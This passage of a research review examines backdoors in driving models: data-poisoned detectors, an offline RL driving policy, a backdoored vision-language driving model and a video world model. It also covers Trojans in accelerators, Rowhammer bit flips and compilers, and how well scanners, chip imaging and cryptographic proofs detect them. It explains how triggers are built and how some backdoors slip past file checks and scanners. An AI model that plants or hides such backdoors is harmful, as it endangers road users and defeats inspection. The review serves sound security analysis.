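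They built no physical trigger. They suggest that a pedestrian could wear a reflective object as a backpack, but the object they illustrate is about 40 centimetres across, and triggers that small rarely made the model detect people as cars in their tests. The simulated trigger also kept all its points at any distance, whereas a real object returns fewer points as it gets farther away. In the MOBA tests at medium distance, the sign worked in 80% of cases when the training data reproduced this thinning and in only 30% when it did not.

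### Backdoors in models that learn to drive

Some newer systems learn more of the driving task than detection, which gives an attacker other things to alter. Chen and colleagues studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to drive from recorded trips. Each moment of a trip has a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ such as steering or braking, and a reward $r_t$. The model looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected total reward,

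$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number of at most 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The attacker adds trips in which other cars move in a particular pattern, such as two cars overtaking at the same time. In these trips, the attacker replaces the correct action with a sudden left turn or sudden braking, and changes the reward to match.

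To create the pattern, Chen and colleagues used temporal logic, a formal way to state where each car must be and when. They simulated the other cars, scored how well their movements met the conditions, and varied the starting positions and speeds until the score was high enough. They also trained the model on trips that clearly failed the conditions, paired with the correct actions, to teach it to ignore traffic that only resembled the pattern. These extra examples reduced the share of test drives in which such harmless traffic caused failures from 78–100% to at most 13%.

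The study reports a poisoning rate of 10%, but the attacker also supplied an equal number of harmless examples, so the attacker's total share of the data was larger. In the MetaDrive simulator, the main model failed to reach its destination in 56% to 100% of drives when the trigger appeared and the target action was a left turn. Without the trigger, it failed in up to 34%. A model that only imitated the recorded actions was less affected on the hardest roads, where it failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it. Smoothing the recorded paths before training reduced failures from sudden braking to between 21% and 31%, but did not prevent the left turns.

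Because the model drove in the simulator, the test measures consequences that detector studies leave out. But the simulator gave the model a summary of its surroundings instead of raw sensor data. A real car would first have to detect and track the other vehicles accurately. The test also assumes an attacker with broad access. A labelling contractor usually marks objects, whereas the steering and braking commands come from the car's own log.

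Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, can also carry a backdoor. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked two versions of DriveVLM, a model that describes traffic scenes and proposes driving decisions. Their trigger combines graffiti on a wall in the camera image with an instruction in a different language from most of the training data. They generated the graffiti with an image model. Averaged over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the attack succeeded in 87% of cases for the smaller version and 90% for the larger one, with almost no false activations.

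An attacker with spray paint could provide only half of this trigger, and would also have to change the car's instructions or wait for a passenger who speaks the right language. The method keeps the original network fixed and trains a small set of extra parameters, so the attacker has to control that training or expect the developer to train the model the same way. Wang and colleagues report that the backdoored model did better on clean tasks, including a gain of 5.49 points in BLEU-1. However, BLEU-1 is a poor measure of driving safety because it measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

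A video world model predicts the next few frames of a drive, and another model can use its internal prediction to plan a path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked one such model, VaViM, using front-camera recordings from nuScenes. The attack inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the four frames the model receives, and left the four frames it has to predict unchanged. The model learned to predict that such a rider will vanish. Because the target frames are genuine footage, a reviewer would have to watch them together with the input frames to notice the rider disappear.

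With a stated poisoning rate of 5%, the rider vanished from the predicted frames in 92.5% of cases. In 86.2% of cases, the rider vanished and the planning model continued forward when it should have slowed or stopped. Both happened in 12.5% of cases with an unpoisoned model. Shuai and colleagues had trained the planning model only on correct paths, so the error must have come from the video model's prediction.

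The 5% is a share of all 34,149 recordings, including those set aside for validation. It corresponds to 1,707 altered sequences in each pass through the data, or about 6% of the 28,130 recordings used for training. The trigger was less specific than an attacker would want. A rider in blue caused the full error in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so a developer who tested the model on ordinary cyclists might discover the problem by accident.

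### Comparing the success rates

The studies alter different things and count different errors, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

| Study | What the attacker alters | Stated poisoning rate | Test | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadFusion | Camera images and labels | 15% | Edited KITTI images | A car's box shrinks | 91–95% |
| MOBA | LiDAR data and labels | 15% | Recordings of a real sign | A car's box shrinks | 90–96% |
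| MIRAGE | LiDAR data | 0.5% | Edited KITTI point clouds | A person becomes a car | 73% |
| Chen and colleagues | Traffic, actions and rewards | 10% | MetaDrive simulator | A drive fails | 56–100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Images, instructions and answers | 2.5–10% | Images with generated graffiti | The model gives the attacker's answer | 87–90% |
| BadDreamer | Video frames before the prediction | 5% | Edited nuScenes video | A rider vanishes and the path continues | 86% |

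Poisoning rates are also hard to compare because studies calculate them over frames, vehicles, trips or short video sequences. The rates come from small public datasets. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would have to alter 50,000 frames in a carmaker's dataset of ten million, which would be much harder than altering 16. The attack would be more practical if a fixed number of poisoned examples were enough regardless of the dataset's size, but none of these studies tested that.

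The detectors are mostly published research models from 2018 to 2022. Carmakers may train larger models with different methods, which could make a backdoor easier or harder to learn. Of the six studies, only *MOBA* tested a real trigger, and none put a backdoored model in control of a real vehicle.

### Which errors reach the planned path

BadFusion, MOBA and Mirage cause errors in the output of a detector that is not connected to a tracker or planner. A tracker ignores brief errors, but a trigger fixed to a car or a person can cause the same error in every frame. With the gains and penalties from the earlier tracking example, a car that a backdoored detector misses in 95% of frames loses about 2.0 points per frame on average, and the tracker would almost never confirm it. At MOBA's rate of 58% on MVX-Net, the gains and penalties nearly cancel, so the car's track might appear and disappear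 by chance.

Shrinking a bounding box is usually less dangerous than making it disappear, although most of the highest success rates are for shrinking. In BadFusion, Chaturvedi and colleagues shrank the boxes by 75%. If that applies to each dimension and the centre stays in place, a car 4 metres long appears to be 1 metre long, and its rear appears 1.5 metres farther away. Under the RSS rule, an error of 1.5 metres matters only when the gap is already close to the minimum. The error in width may matter more, because a car 1.8 metres wide would appear to be 45 centimetres wide, and a planner could leave too little space when passing it.

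Turning a pedestrian into a car still leaves an obstacle in the right place, and a planner would normally brake for either. The planner might predict the wrong movement, however, since pedestrians, unlike cars, can step sideways. The 26% of cases in which Mirage made a person disappear without a replacement would be more likely to cause a collision than the 73% in the headline result.

BadDreamer comes closer to real driving because it measures the planned path. But Shuai and colleagues only compared each path with the correct response and did not let the car follow it. A real system would plan again a fraction of a second later, using new camera images in which the rider is closer, and the backdoor would have to keep working. It might do so, since the trigger worked best when the rider was visible in every frame. Even then, a separate emergency braking system with its own radar could still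 stop the car.

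## Experiments with Trojans in chips, memory and compilers

A carmaker can train a model on clean data, confirm that it has no backdoor, and still get wrong answers from it on the road. Before the car can run the model, a compiler translates the file that the engineers tested into instructions for a particular chip. The car's computer loads those instructions into memory along with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An accelerator, a chip designed for neural-network arithmetic, then does the calculations. Tampering at any of these steps can change the model's answers without changing the original file.

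Each layer of a neural network computes

$$H_l = f_l(W_l H_{l-1}),$$

where $H_{l-1}$ holds the values from the previous layer, $W_l$ the weights, and $f_l$ a simple function applied to each result. An attacker can change the values $H$ inside the accelerator, change the weights $W$ on their way there, or have the compiler change the sequence of operations.

### Early accelerator Trojans

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, proposed a circuit that changes $H$. The circuit compares the values entering one layer with those that a chosen image would produce. If they match, it alters the outputs of a few neurons so that the later layers produce a wrong answer. The attacker works in the chip's supply chain and knows the network's structure and weights, which Clements and Lao assume the designer may have wired into the chip. The attacker does not need the training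 or test data.

They tested the idea in software on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified the chosen image in 95% to 100% of trials, and its predictions on the test images did not change. They built no circuit, so they used the number of altered neurons to estimate how much hardware the attack would change. According to the abstract, altering 0.03% of the neurons in one layer was enough to force a specified answer. In the results table, however, 0.03% is the figure for attacks that accept any wrong answer, and the figure for attacks that force a particular one is 0.39%. In a layer of 5,880 neurons, these percentages are about 2 and 23 neurons.

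This trigger would be difficult to use in a car, because a camera never records the same image twice. Clements and Lao suggest that the circuit could also respond to values close to the expected ones, but a looser match would make accidental activation more likely.

*Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) needs no special image because it gives the attacker control of both the accelerator and the software that prepares models for it. The attacker trains the network so that all its weights together give correct answers, but a selected subset alone gives wrong ones. When a signal inside the chip activates the Trojan, the circuit replaces the contributions of the other weights with zero.

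In tests on CIFAR-10, the selected weights swapped the labels for airplanes and cars. With the Trojan active, the network labelled 95.2% of airplanes as cars and 90.1% of cars as airplanes, for a reported success rate of 92.6%. With the Trojan inactive, its accuracy was 91.78%, against the original network's 91.79%. A version for accelerators that divide the work differently succeeded in only 70.4% of cases. The added hardware was one wire and one logic gate, which fitted into an existing block of the chip in a simple simulation.

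A customer who tested the delivered model in software would see nothing wrong, because the software would use all the weights. The weights differ from those of a model trained without the Trojan, but if the supplier did the training, the customer has no clean model to compare them with.

*A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) criticised triggers that depend on a special image, since the user may never show it to the system. In the paper's Input Interception Attack, the circuit monitors the values in one layer and activates when any of them falls in a rare range. It then replaces the next input image with a stored one and resets itself. The attacker is a contractor who builds the network into hardware and has its structure, its weights and sample images (100 in the experiment).

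The circuit used 0.9% more look-up tables, the basic building blocks of a reconfigurable chip, in one network and about 2% more in another. It activated on 20 of 1,000 images. The study reports no misclassification rate, so it does not show how much damage the circuit does.

At ten camera frames per second, a 2% activation rate would replace a frame about every five seconds. Someone could notice this in testing, yet each activation affects only one frame, and a tracker would easily maintain an established track through that. The attacker would need a rarer trigger and a longer-lasting effect.

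None of these three studies put a Trojan in a camera chip, but image replacement would work well there. A circuit in the camera's processor could substitute a stored picture without any information about the network that receives it. It would need a different trigger, because the layer values exist only in the accelerator. It would sit in a similar position to the LiDAR Trojan.

### A Trojan that the attacker programs later

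Chip designers usually finish an accelerator before anyone has trained the models that will run on it, so an attacker can't yet design a Trojan around particular weights. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, solved this problem by splitting the attack into two steps. First, someone in the supply chain adds a circuit that can replace weights but holds no replacements yet. After the car is on the road, the attacker extracts its model, works out which weights to change, and loads the new values into the circuit. The second step could take place during a workshop visit or through remote access. Every car a manufacturer makes could carry the circuit, while the attacker loads replacement weights in only a few.

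The circuit has little storage, so the backdoor must change very few weights. Warnecke and colleagues looked for the smallest change $\delta$ to the original weights $\theta^*$ that keeps ordinary stop signs correct and makes signs with the trigger $T$ produce the attacker's answer:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_0 \quad\text{such that}\quad f_{\theta^*+\delta}(x)=y_s,\quad f_{\theta^*+\delta}(x+T)=y_t .$$

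Here $\|\delta\|_0$ counts the changed weights, $y_s$ is "stop" and $y_t$ is "right of way". They design the trigger to excite one neuron strongly, so they can confine most of the changes to that neuron's connections. They photographed 30 stop signs in their own city instead of using the training data.

Accelerators often round weights to 8-bit integers to save memory and time. This step, called quantization, complicates the search for weights to change. The spacing between the available values depends on the largest and smallest weights, so one extreme new weight can shift nearly all the others. In one test, changing two weights was enough before quantization, but 43,739 stored values differed afterwards. A method that penalised large changes had to alter seven weights but left the rest unchanged.

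Warnecke and colleagues then put the Trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on a development board with an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The model classified German traffic signs. Seven changes had achieved 90% success before quantization. On the board, with 30 replaced weights, the model misclassified 78% of stop signs with the trigger as right-of-way signs, and the rate levelled off at 83% beyond 40 replacements. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, as in the quantized model without a backdoor. The Trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and added no delay.

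The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage is correct only for the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights, whereas a network of this type has more than 14 million. The 30 weights are therefore a much smaller share of the whole model than the paper claims, which makes the result stronger.

The hardware figure, by contrast, may be too low. Warnecke and colleagues loaded the new weights by reconfiguring the FPGA and left out the separate programming interface that a Trojan in a fixed, mass-produced chip would need. The attacker would also need a way to reach that interface from outside.

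The replacement happens inside the accelerator, so the model file's cryptographic hash stays correct and a backdoor detector that examines the file finds nothing. Engineers could compare the accelerator's outputs with those of the same quantized model run in software, but the two would differ noticeably only on images with the trigger. Finding the circuit would require imaging the chip layer by layer and interpreting an unfamiliar design.

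A success rate of 78% per image could be enough to mislead a car that reads a sign several times. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong about 93% of the time. Real errors on the same sign would probably occur together, so some signs would fool the car almost every time and others hardly at all. The trigger covered 6.25% of the image, so it would be a square a quarter as wide as a sign that filled the picture. The board processed images from a dataset, not a live camera, and a car with stop signs on its map might ignore the wrong reading.

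### Flipped bits in memory

An attacker can also change weights without altering the chip's design. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and frequent access to one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. Rowhammer attacks exploit this effect to let a program change bits that it has no permission to write.

Flipping a single bit can greatly change a weight's value. A standard 32-bit floating-point number uses 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent and 23 for its digits. Flipping one particular exponent bit turns a weight of 0.1 into 1.6, 16 times its original value, while flipping the last digit bit changes it by less than one part in eight million.

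Earlier backdoor attacks of this kind had to flip tens or hundreds of bits, which Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, call infeasible. Their method selects a single bit to flip in a full-precision model. On four image collections, including German traffic signs, the attack succeeded for 99.6% of triggered images on average and lowered normal accuracy by 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% for quantized models, with no average loss of accuracy, even though one flip in an 8-bit weight can move its value by at most about half its range. That study used CIFAR-10, house numbers and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but no traffic signs.

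These rates measure how often the backdoor works once the bit has changed, not the chance that an attacker can flip the right bit in a particular car. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that memory chips differ from one device to the next, so an attacker can't count on any given bit being vulnerable. Warnecke and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single flip could take days.

*BridgeHammer* (2026) reverses the order of the search. The attacker first maps which bits flip reliably in the target's own memory, then designs a backdoor from those bits. This avoids looking for a bit that may not exist, but it ties the attack to one device. The attack worked on ordinary DDR4, a type of memory common in PCs, despite its built-in protection against Rowhammer. Error-correcting memory, which can repair single flipped bits, would be harder to attack.

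The attacker must also run a program on the computer that holds the model. A car's driving computer runs far fewer outside programs than a shared server, so getting a program onto it could be the hardest part. Checking the stored file cannot detect the backdoor, because the file on disk never changes. Restarting the computer reloads the original weights, which removes the evidence, as *ROBBIN* notes. It also removes the backdoor, so the attacker has to start over.

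Some attacks on memory need less knowledge of the model because they target code instead of weights. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, flipping one bit in a code library shared by many machine-learning programs reduced the accuracy of several models, including one for traffic signs, to the level of guessing. The same bits worked almost equally well against different models. The flip has no trigger and ruins every answer, so it is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor, and a car that monitors its own perception would probably detect it.

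*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) examined compiled models and found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per program. Of the successful attacks, 71% needed only one bit flip. Some bits were vulnerable in every program with the same network structure, whatever its weights. An attacker who knew that a carmaker used a published design could therefore prepare an attack without obtaining the trained model.

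### Backdoors that appear during compilation

A compiler rewrites a model to make it run fast, so engineers expect the result to look different from the original. An attacker who controls the compiler can therefore hide extra operations among the changes. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks. The altered compiler added a branch to the model that checks each input for a hidden pattern and replaces the model's answer if it finds one. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on clean inputs.

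The added branch does not depend on the weights, so retraining the model would not help if the carmaker compiled it again with the same tool. Tests with random images would not help either, because the image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, which makes it about as hard to guess as a 300-bit password. Clifford and colleagues describe three ways the attack could reach a victim: the victim downloads a precompiled model, installs a compiler without checking its code, or accepts a malicious contribution to an existing compiler.

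This trigger is poorly suited to a road attack because it requires certain pixel values to be exactly equal. If a camera photographed a printed pattern, changing light, sensor noise and image compression would probably make those values differ. An attacker would have to insert the pattern into the digital image, which requires control of the camera's data as well as the compiler. Clifford and colleagues chose a simple trigger for their demonstration and note that a malicious compiler could use others, but they did not show that a physical trigger would work as reliably.

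A backdoor can also appear when nobody has tampered with the compiler. Compilers reorder operations for speed, and because computers round their results, the new order can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured the effect on ordinary models and found differences of around a millionth or less, too small to change any of the predictions they sampled.

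They then built models that magnify these differences. An early layer has a threshold that the trigger almost reaches in the original model and just exceeds in the compiled one. Later layers turn that difference into a different answer. The trigger did no better than chance before compilation, but afterwards it worked in 96.6% to 100% of cases across six image models, three compilers and two types of processor. The original and compiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of clean images. Four backdoor detectors gave the original models much the same scores as clean models.

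The attacker in this study trains the model and publishes it for others to download. Knowing the victim's compiler helps the attacker, though the attack on some models also worked with compilers they were not designed for. A carmaker that trained its own model would avoid this attack. Further training of a downloaded model would probably disturb the attack's threshold, which depends on differences of a millionth. The attack succeeded with TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for its own processors. Nvidia supplies computers for self-driving cars, so this test is the closest to automotive practice, although the model was a small CIFAR-10 classifier.

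Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found what they call natural triggers in 31 of them. They searched for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that rounding could change which was higher. This shows that compilation can change an answer without an attacker, but "backdoor" seems too strong a term, because a detector that can barely tell a van from a truck will switch between them anyway, and a tracker has to cope with that.

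Converting a model from one file format to another also gives an attacker a chance to insert a Trojan. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites reports by the security company Protect AI of models on public download sites with hidden branches added during export. The survey calls them the first confirmed cases outside research, but its evidence is second-hand and concerns public models rather than a carmaker's software. Unlike a flipped bit or an accelerator Trojan, such a branch is present in the exported file, so an engineer could find it by comparing the file's structure with the original design, but not by testing only the original model.

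### What each attacker must know

The partial-information attacker in the LiDAR studies doesn't need to know anything about any model. But most attackers who want to cause a precise error through a chip or memory need the model's weights, and some need them before the chip is made.

| Attack | Where the attacker needs access | Knowledge of the model | Checks on the original file that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
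| Clements and Lao | Chip design or factory | Structure and weights | All, since the file is unchanged |
| *Hu-Fu* | Accelerator and its software | Full, because the attacker trains it | Accuracy tests |
| Odetola and colleagues | Hardware implementation | Structure, weights and sample images | All, since the file is unchanged |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Chip supply chain, then the car | Structure and weights, obtained later | All, since the file is unchanged |
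| One-bit backdoor | A program on the car's computer | Structure and weights | All, since only the copy in memory changes |
| Clifford and colleagues | Compiler | None of the weights | All, since the backdoor comes later |
| Chen, Peng and colleagues | A published model | Full, because the attacker trains it | Accuracy tests and four backdoor detectors |

A malicious compiler is the closest to the LiDAR Trojan in how little the attacker must know, but it gives the attacker more control. The LiDAR attacker changes the input and relies on the detector, the tracker and the fusion software to respond as intended. The compiler can write the wrong answer directly into the model's output, although it can't control the outputs of the car's other models.

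A digital signature would not prevent all of these attacks. If a carmaker signs only the original file, the compiled version remains unverified, but if it signs the compiled version, it may be certifying a backdoor that the compiler added. The signature protects the file only from later changes, and not from a flipped bit in memory or a weight that the accelerator replaces.

### From small classifiers to a driving computer

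Jin and colleagues observe that most of the research they reviewed was done in laboratories on standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR. The same is largely true of the studies in this section. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and shows one object in the middle. A nuScenes camera image has about 1,400 times as many pixels and may show dozens of objects, and a detector has to find each one before classifying it. A trigger that changes the label of a whole image may not make a detector miss one pedestrian among many.

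Warnecke and colleagues provide the best evidence for cars because they ran a working Trojan on a real accelerator and tested it on a driving task, but they used a development board and a sign classifier without a tracker, planner or second sensor. The memory attacks used real faults in physical chips, but the chips were ordinary computer memory. The compiler results should carry over to cars most easily, since a compiler performs the same kinds of operations on a large detector as on a small classifier, though nobody in these studies compiled a full driving system.

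An attack on a driving computer could also be worse than these tests suggest. If one accelerator runs both the camera and LiDAR networks, or one compiler prepares them, a single Trojan could remove the same pedestrian from both sets of detections, and fusion would have no conflict to detect. The attacker would need a suitable backdoor for each network and a trigger that both sensors can register. Running the two networks on chips from different suppliers, with different compilers, would force the attacker to compromise both supply chains.

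## Proofs and trials of Trojan detection

A carmaker that buys a chip, a model or a sensor can test it, compare it with its design, scan it for signs of tampering, or check what code it runs. Researchers have measured how often some of these methods succeed, and cryptographers have proved that no practical test would detect certain backdoors.

### How much functional testing covers

A functional test feeds inputs to a device and checks the outputs, so it finds a Trojan only if one of the inputs sets off the trigger. Suppose the trigger is one particular value of a 64-bit number. A billion different tests a second, kept up for a year, would cover

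$$\frac{10^9 \times 3.16\times 10^7}{2^{64}} \approx 0.0017$$

of the possible values, or about 0.17%. Covering all of them would take 585 years. The same equipment would get through every 32-bit value in 4.3 seconds.

A longer trigger needs more circuitry or code, and takes longer to deliver if the attacker sends it from outside, but a short trigger may go off by accident. If a Trojan compares its trigger with a million random values a second, a 32-bit trigger would activate about every 72 minutes. A 48-bit trigger would activate about once a day somewhere in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, and the tester could cover every value in just over three days. With 64 bits, there would be one accidental activation in the fleet in about 140 years, and the tester would have almost no chance of finding the trigger. Real sensor readings are not uniformly random, however,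 so some triggers come up far more often than in this calculation, as when sunlight activated the LiDAR malware.

Actual factory tests are even less likely to find a Trojan, because engineers design them to catch manufacturing faults. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains that engineers generate the tests from the Trojan-free design, usually for specific types of fault such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Some chips test themselves and compress the results into a short check value. Different results can produce the same value, so an attacker can design a Trojan that leaves the check value unchanged. Adding a detection circuit to the chip helps only if the manufacturer does not alter that circuit too.

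### Comparing a chip with its design

An inspector can instead look for the extra or altered circuitry, without guessing the trigger. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested this approach on four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The red team created mismatches between the chips and their layout files by swapping standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip. The blue team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the layouts.

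The blue team found 37 of 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four chips. The trade magazine Electronics For You reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. More than nine in ten alarms were therefore false, but a person can check 500 cells by eye.

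The misses could have come from poor images or from cells that look alike. To find out which, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the same photographs in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They compared the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They scored every pair of equally wide cells with different functions by the share of dots that matched, so a pair with 12 of 16 dots matching would score 0.75.

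Most pairs were easy to tell apart, but five pairs in the 28-nanometre library had a similarity score of 1, as did one pair at 90 nanometres and one at 40. Many of the most similar pairs do opposite things, such as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Better focus would not distinguish cells whose visible parts are the same, but costlier techniques that show differences in the silicon itself might.

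The new method detected all 40 of the original changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But when Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between the most similar cells, it missed most swaps within the five matching pairs at 28 nanometres. The red team had not chosen its swaps for similarity, so the original hit rate of 92.5% is weak evidence of how well detection would work against an attacker who does.

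Dorschel and colleagues also designed a Trojan for a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor give every program full privileges, with no new wiring. They did not manufacture either chip but argued from the existing cell images that an inspector would see nothing wrong. The argument is weaker for the 65-nanometre version, where no pair of cells matched perfectly and their own method missed about 20% of swaps or fewer for most of the closest pairs. At a 20% miss rate, it would miss all three swaps less than 1% of the time if the misses were independent. The Trojan also has no trigger, so a program that tried to use forbidden resources would reveal it.

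A chip designer can avoid the problem by identifying the look-alike cells beforehand and leaving them out of the design. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the chip's area or speed.

Imaging also destroys the chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images* (2022) points out that a foundry could alter only some of the chips in a batch. If 5 chips in a batch of 100 contain the Trojan and an inspector destroys 3 at random, the chance of missing all 5 is 86%. The inspector would have to destroy 45 chips to have a 95% chance of catching at least one with the Trojan. Comparing a chip with its layout can reveal only changes made after the layout was finished. If a contractor put the Trojan into the design, the chip and the layout will match.

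Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room for extra circuitry. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which 23 designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the experts could exploit.

### Scanning a trained model

A trained model has no layout to compare it with, since nobody specifies its weights in advance. The largest trials of model scanners come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the trials. Evaluators trained many models, some clean and some with backdoors, and gave part of the collection to competing research teams. The teams then submitted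 scanners, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen.

Two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion, did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has similar models known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces a wrong answer. If it finds one that works suspiciously well, the scanner reports a backdoor.

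Searching for a trigger is much harder in an object detector than in a classifier, because one image can produce thousands of candidate boxes and the trigger may affect any of them. A scanner called ODSCAN picks one class and another that the backdoor might turn it into, such as two animals, and places a trial patch near objects of the first class. It adjusts the patch to push all the boxes toward the second class, and after a few steps narrows the search to the boxes that respond most strongly. It also restricts the patch to polygons, on the assumption that an attacker in the physical world would probably use something like a sticker. Scanners adapted from image classification needed about 50 hours per detector, whereas ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds.

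ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy on 594 detectors, 290 of them backdoored, compared with 61% for the adapted scanners. The contest used AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best trigger-inversion results for object detectors were 0.96 in 2022 and 0.93 in 2023, when the contest included more kinds of detector and more datasets. The reported AUC for a 2022 round with street-sign classifiers was 0.86.

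These are good results, but half of the test models had backdoors, and a carmaker would expect a far smaller share. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner were wrong 6% of the time on clean and backdoored models alike, it would flag about 60 clean models and probably the backdoored one, so only about one alarm in 65 would be real. The 6% is an assumption based on the average accuracy, because Reese and colleagues do not give ODSCAN's false-alarm rate separately.

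False alarms are also hard to resolve. Clean models often pick up accidental shortcuts from their training data, which the programme calls natural Trojans. ODSCAN can find patches that succeed more than half the time in a clean detector, while the patches it recovers from a backdoored detector often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. Because these rates overlap, ODSCAN also compares how confident the detector is in the changed boxes. A carmaker might still want to know about a natural Trojan, because an attacker could exploit it with a sticker, but finding one would not show that anyone had tampered with the model.

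ODSCAN searches for a patch in a camera image that turns one class of object into another. The backdoors in the BadFusion and MOBA experiments shrink or remove bounding boxes, and MOBA's trigger is in the LiDAR data. A scanner for these backdoors would need a different search objective, and for MOBA it would also need to search point clouds.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a better scanner could ever settle the matter. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a client. An honest company would deliver a classifier $h$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker delivers $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ for which

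$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish $\tilde h$ from $h$ without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of result. The more general one applies to any classifier but assumes an inspector who can only submit inputs and look at the answers. The attacker builds the backdoor from a digital signature scheme, which software companies also use to sign updates. The backdoored classifier gives the wrong answer when the input hides a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. If the scheme is secure, the inspector cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, and someone who sees a backdoored input cannot use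 it to make another. The proof does not cover an inspector who reads the model's code, where the signature check might be visible.

The other kind of result holds even if the inspector has the complete model and all the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple types of model. The proof for random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves and trains only the last step, assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution. The proof for a network with a single hidden layer of random weights assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a large group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph. Most cryptographers believe both assumptions,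 but nobody has proved them.

The stronger result does not cover camera or LiDAR detectors, which have many trained layers and output bounding boxes. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether attackers could do the same with other popular training methods. They also do not prove that every backdoor is undetectable, and they note that existing statistical defences would probably expose one planted by poisoning the training data, the method used in most of the driving studies. The theorems also assume that the attacker controls the training, so a carmaker that trains its own model with its own random numbers faces a weaker attacker.

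The trigger also differs. The attacker in the proofs calculates a separate, exact change for each input, and a signature with one wrong bit is invalid. Like the exact pixel pattern in the compiler backdoor, such a change would probably not survive being printed and photographed.

### How a theorem and a good score can both be right

A scanner's score is an average over the backdoors that the testers chose to include. The theorems prove that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient scanner. A scanner could therefore find every backdoor made by data poisoning and still do no better than guessing on one made by Goldwasser's method.

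For attacks on the road, some theory also favours the defender. A team from Indiana University, whose work Reese and colleagues include, measured how far a backdoored model's task departs from the normal one. They call this the task distance $d$, and a larger distance makes a backdoor easier to detect. If triggered inputs are more common in the attacker's version of the task than in normal use, then

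$$d \le \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B).$$

Here $\Pr(B)$ is the share of normal inputs on which the trigger would work, $\beta$ measures how heavily the attacker's training emphasises triggered inputs, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An attacker can keep the distance small by making the trigger work on few inputs. A sticker that has to work at dusk, in rain and from several angles needs a larger $\Pr(B)$, which raises the upper bound on the distance and gives a scanner more to detect.

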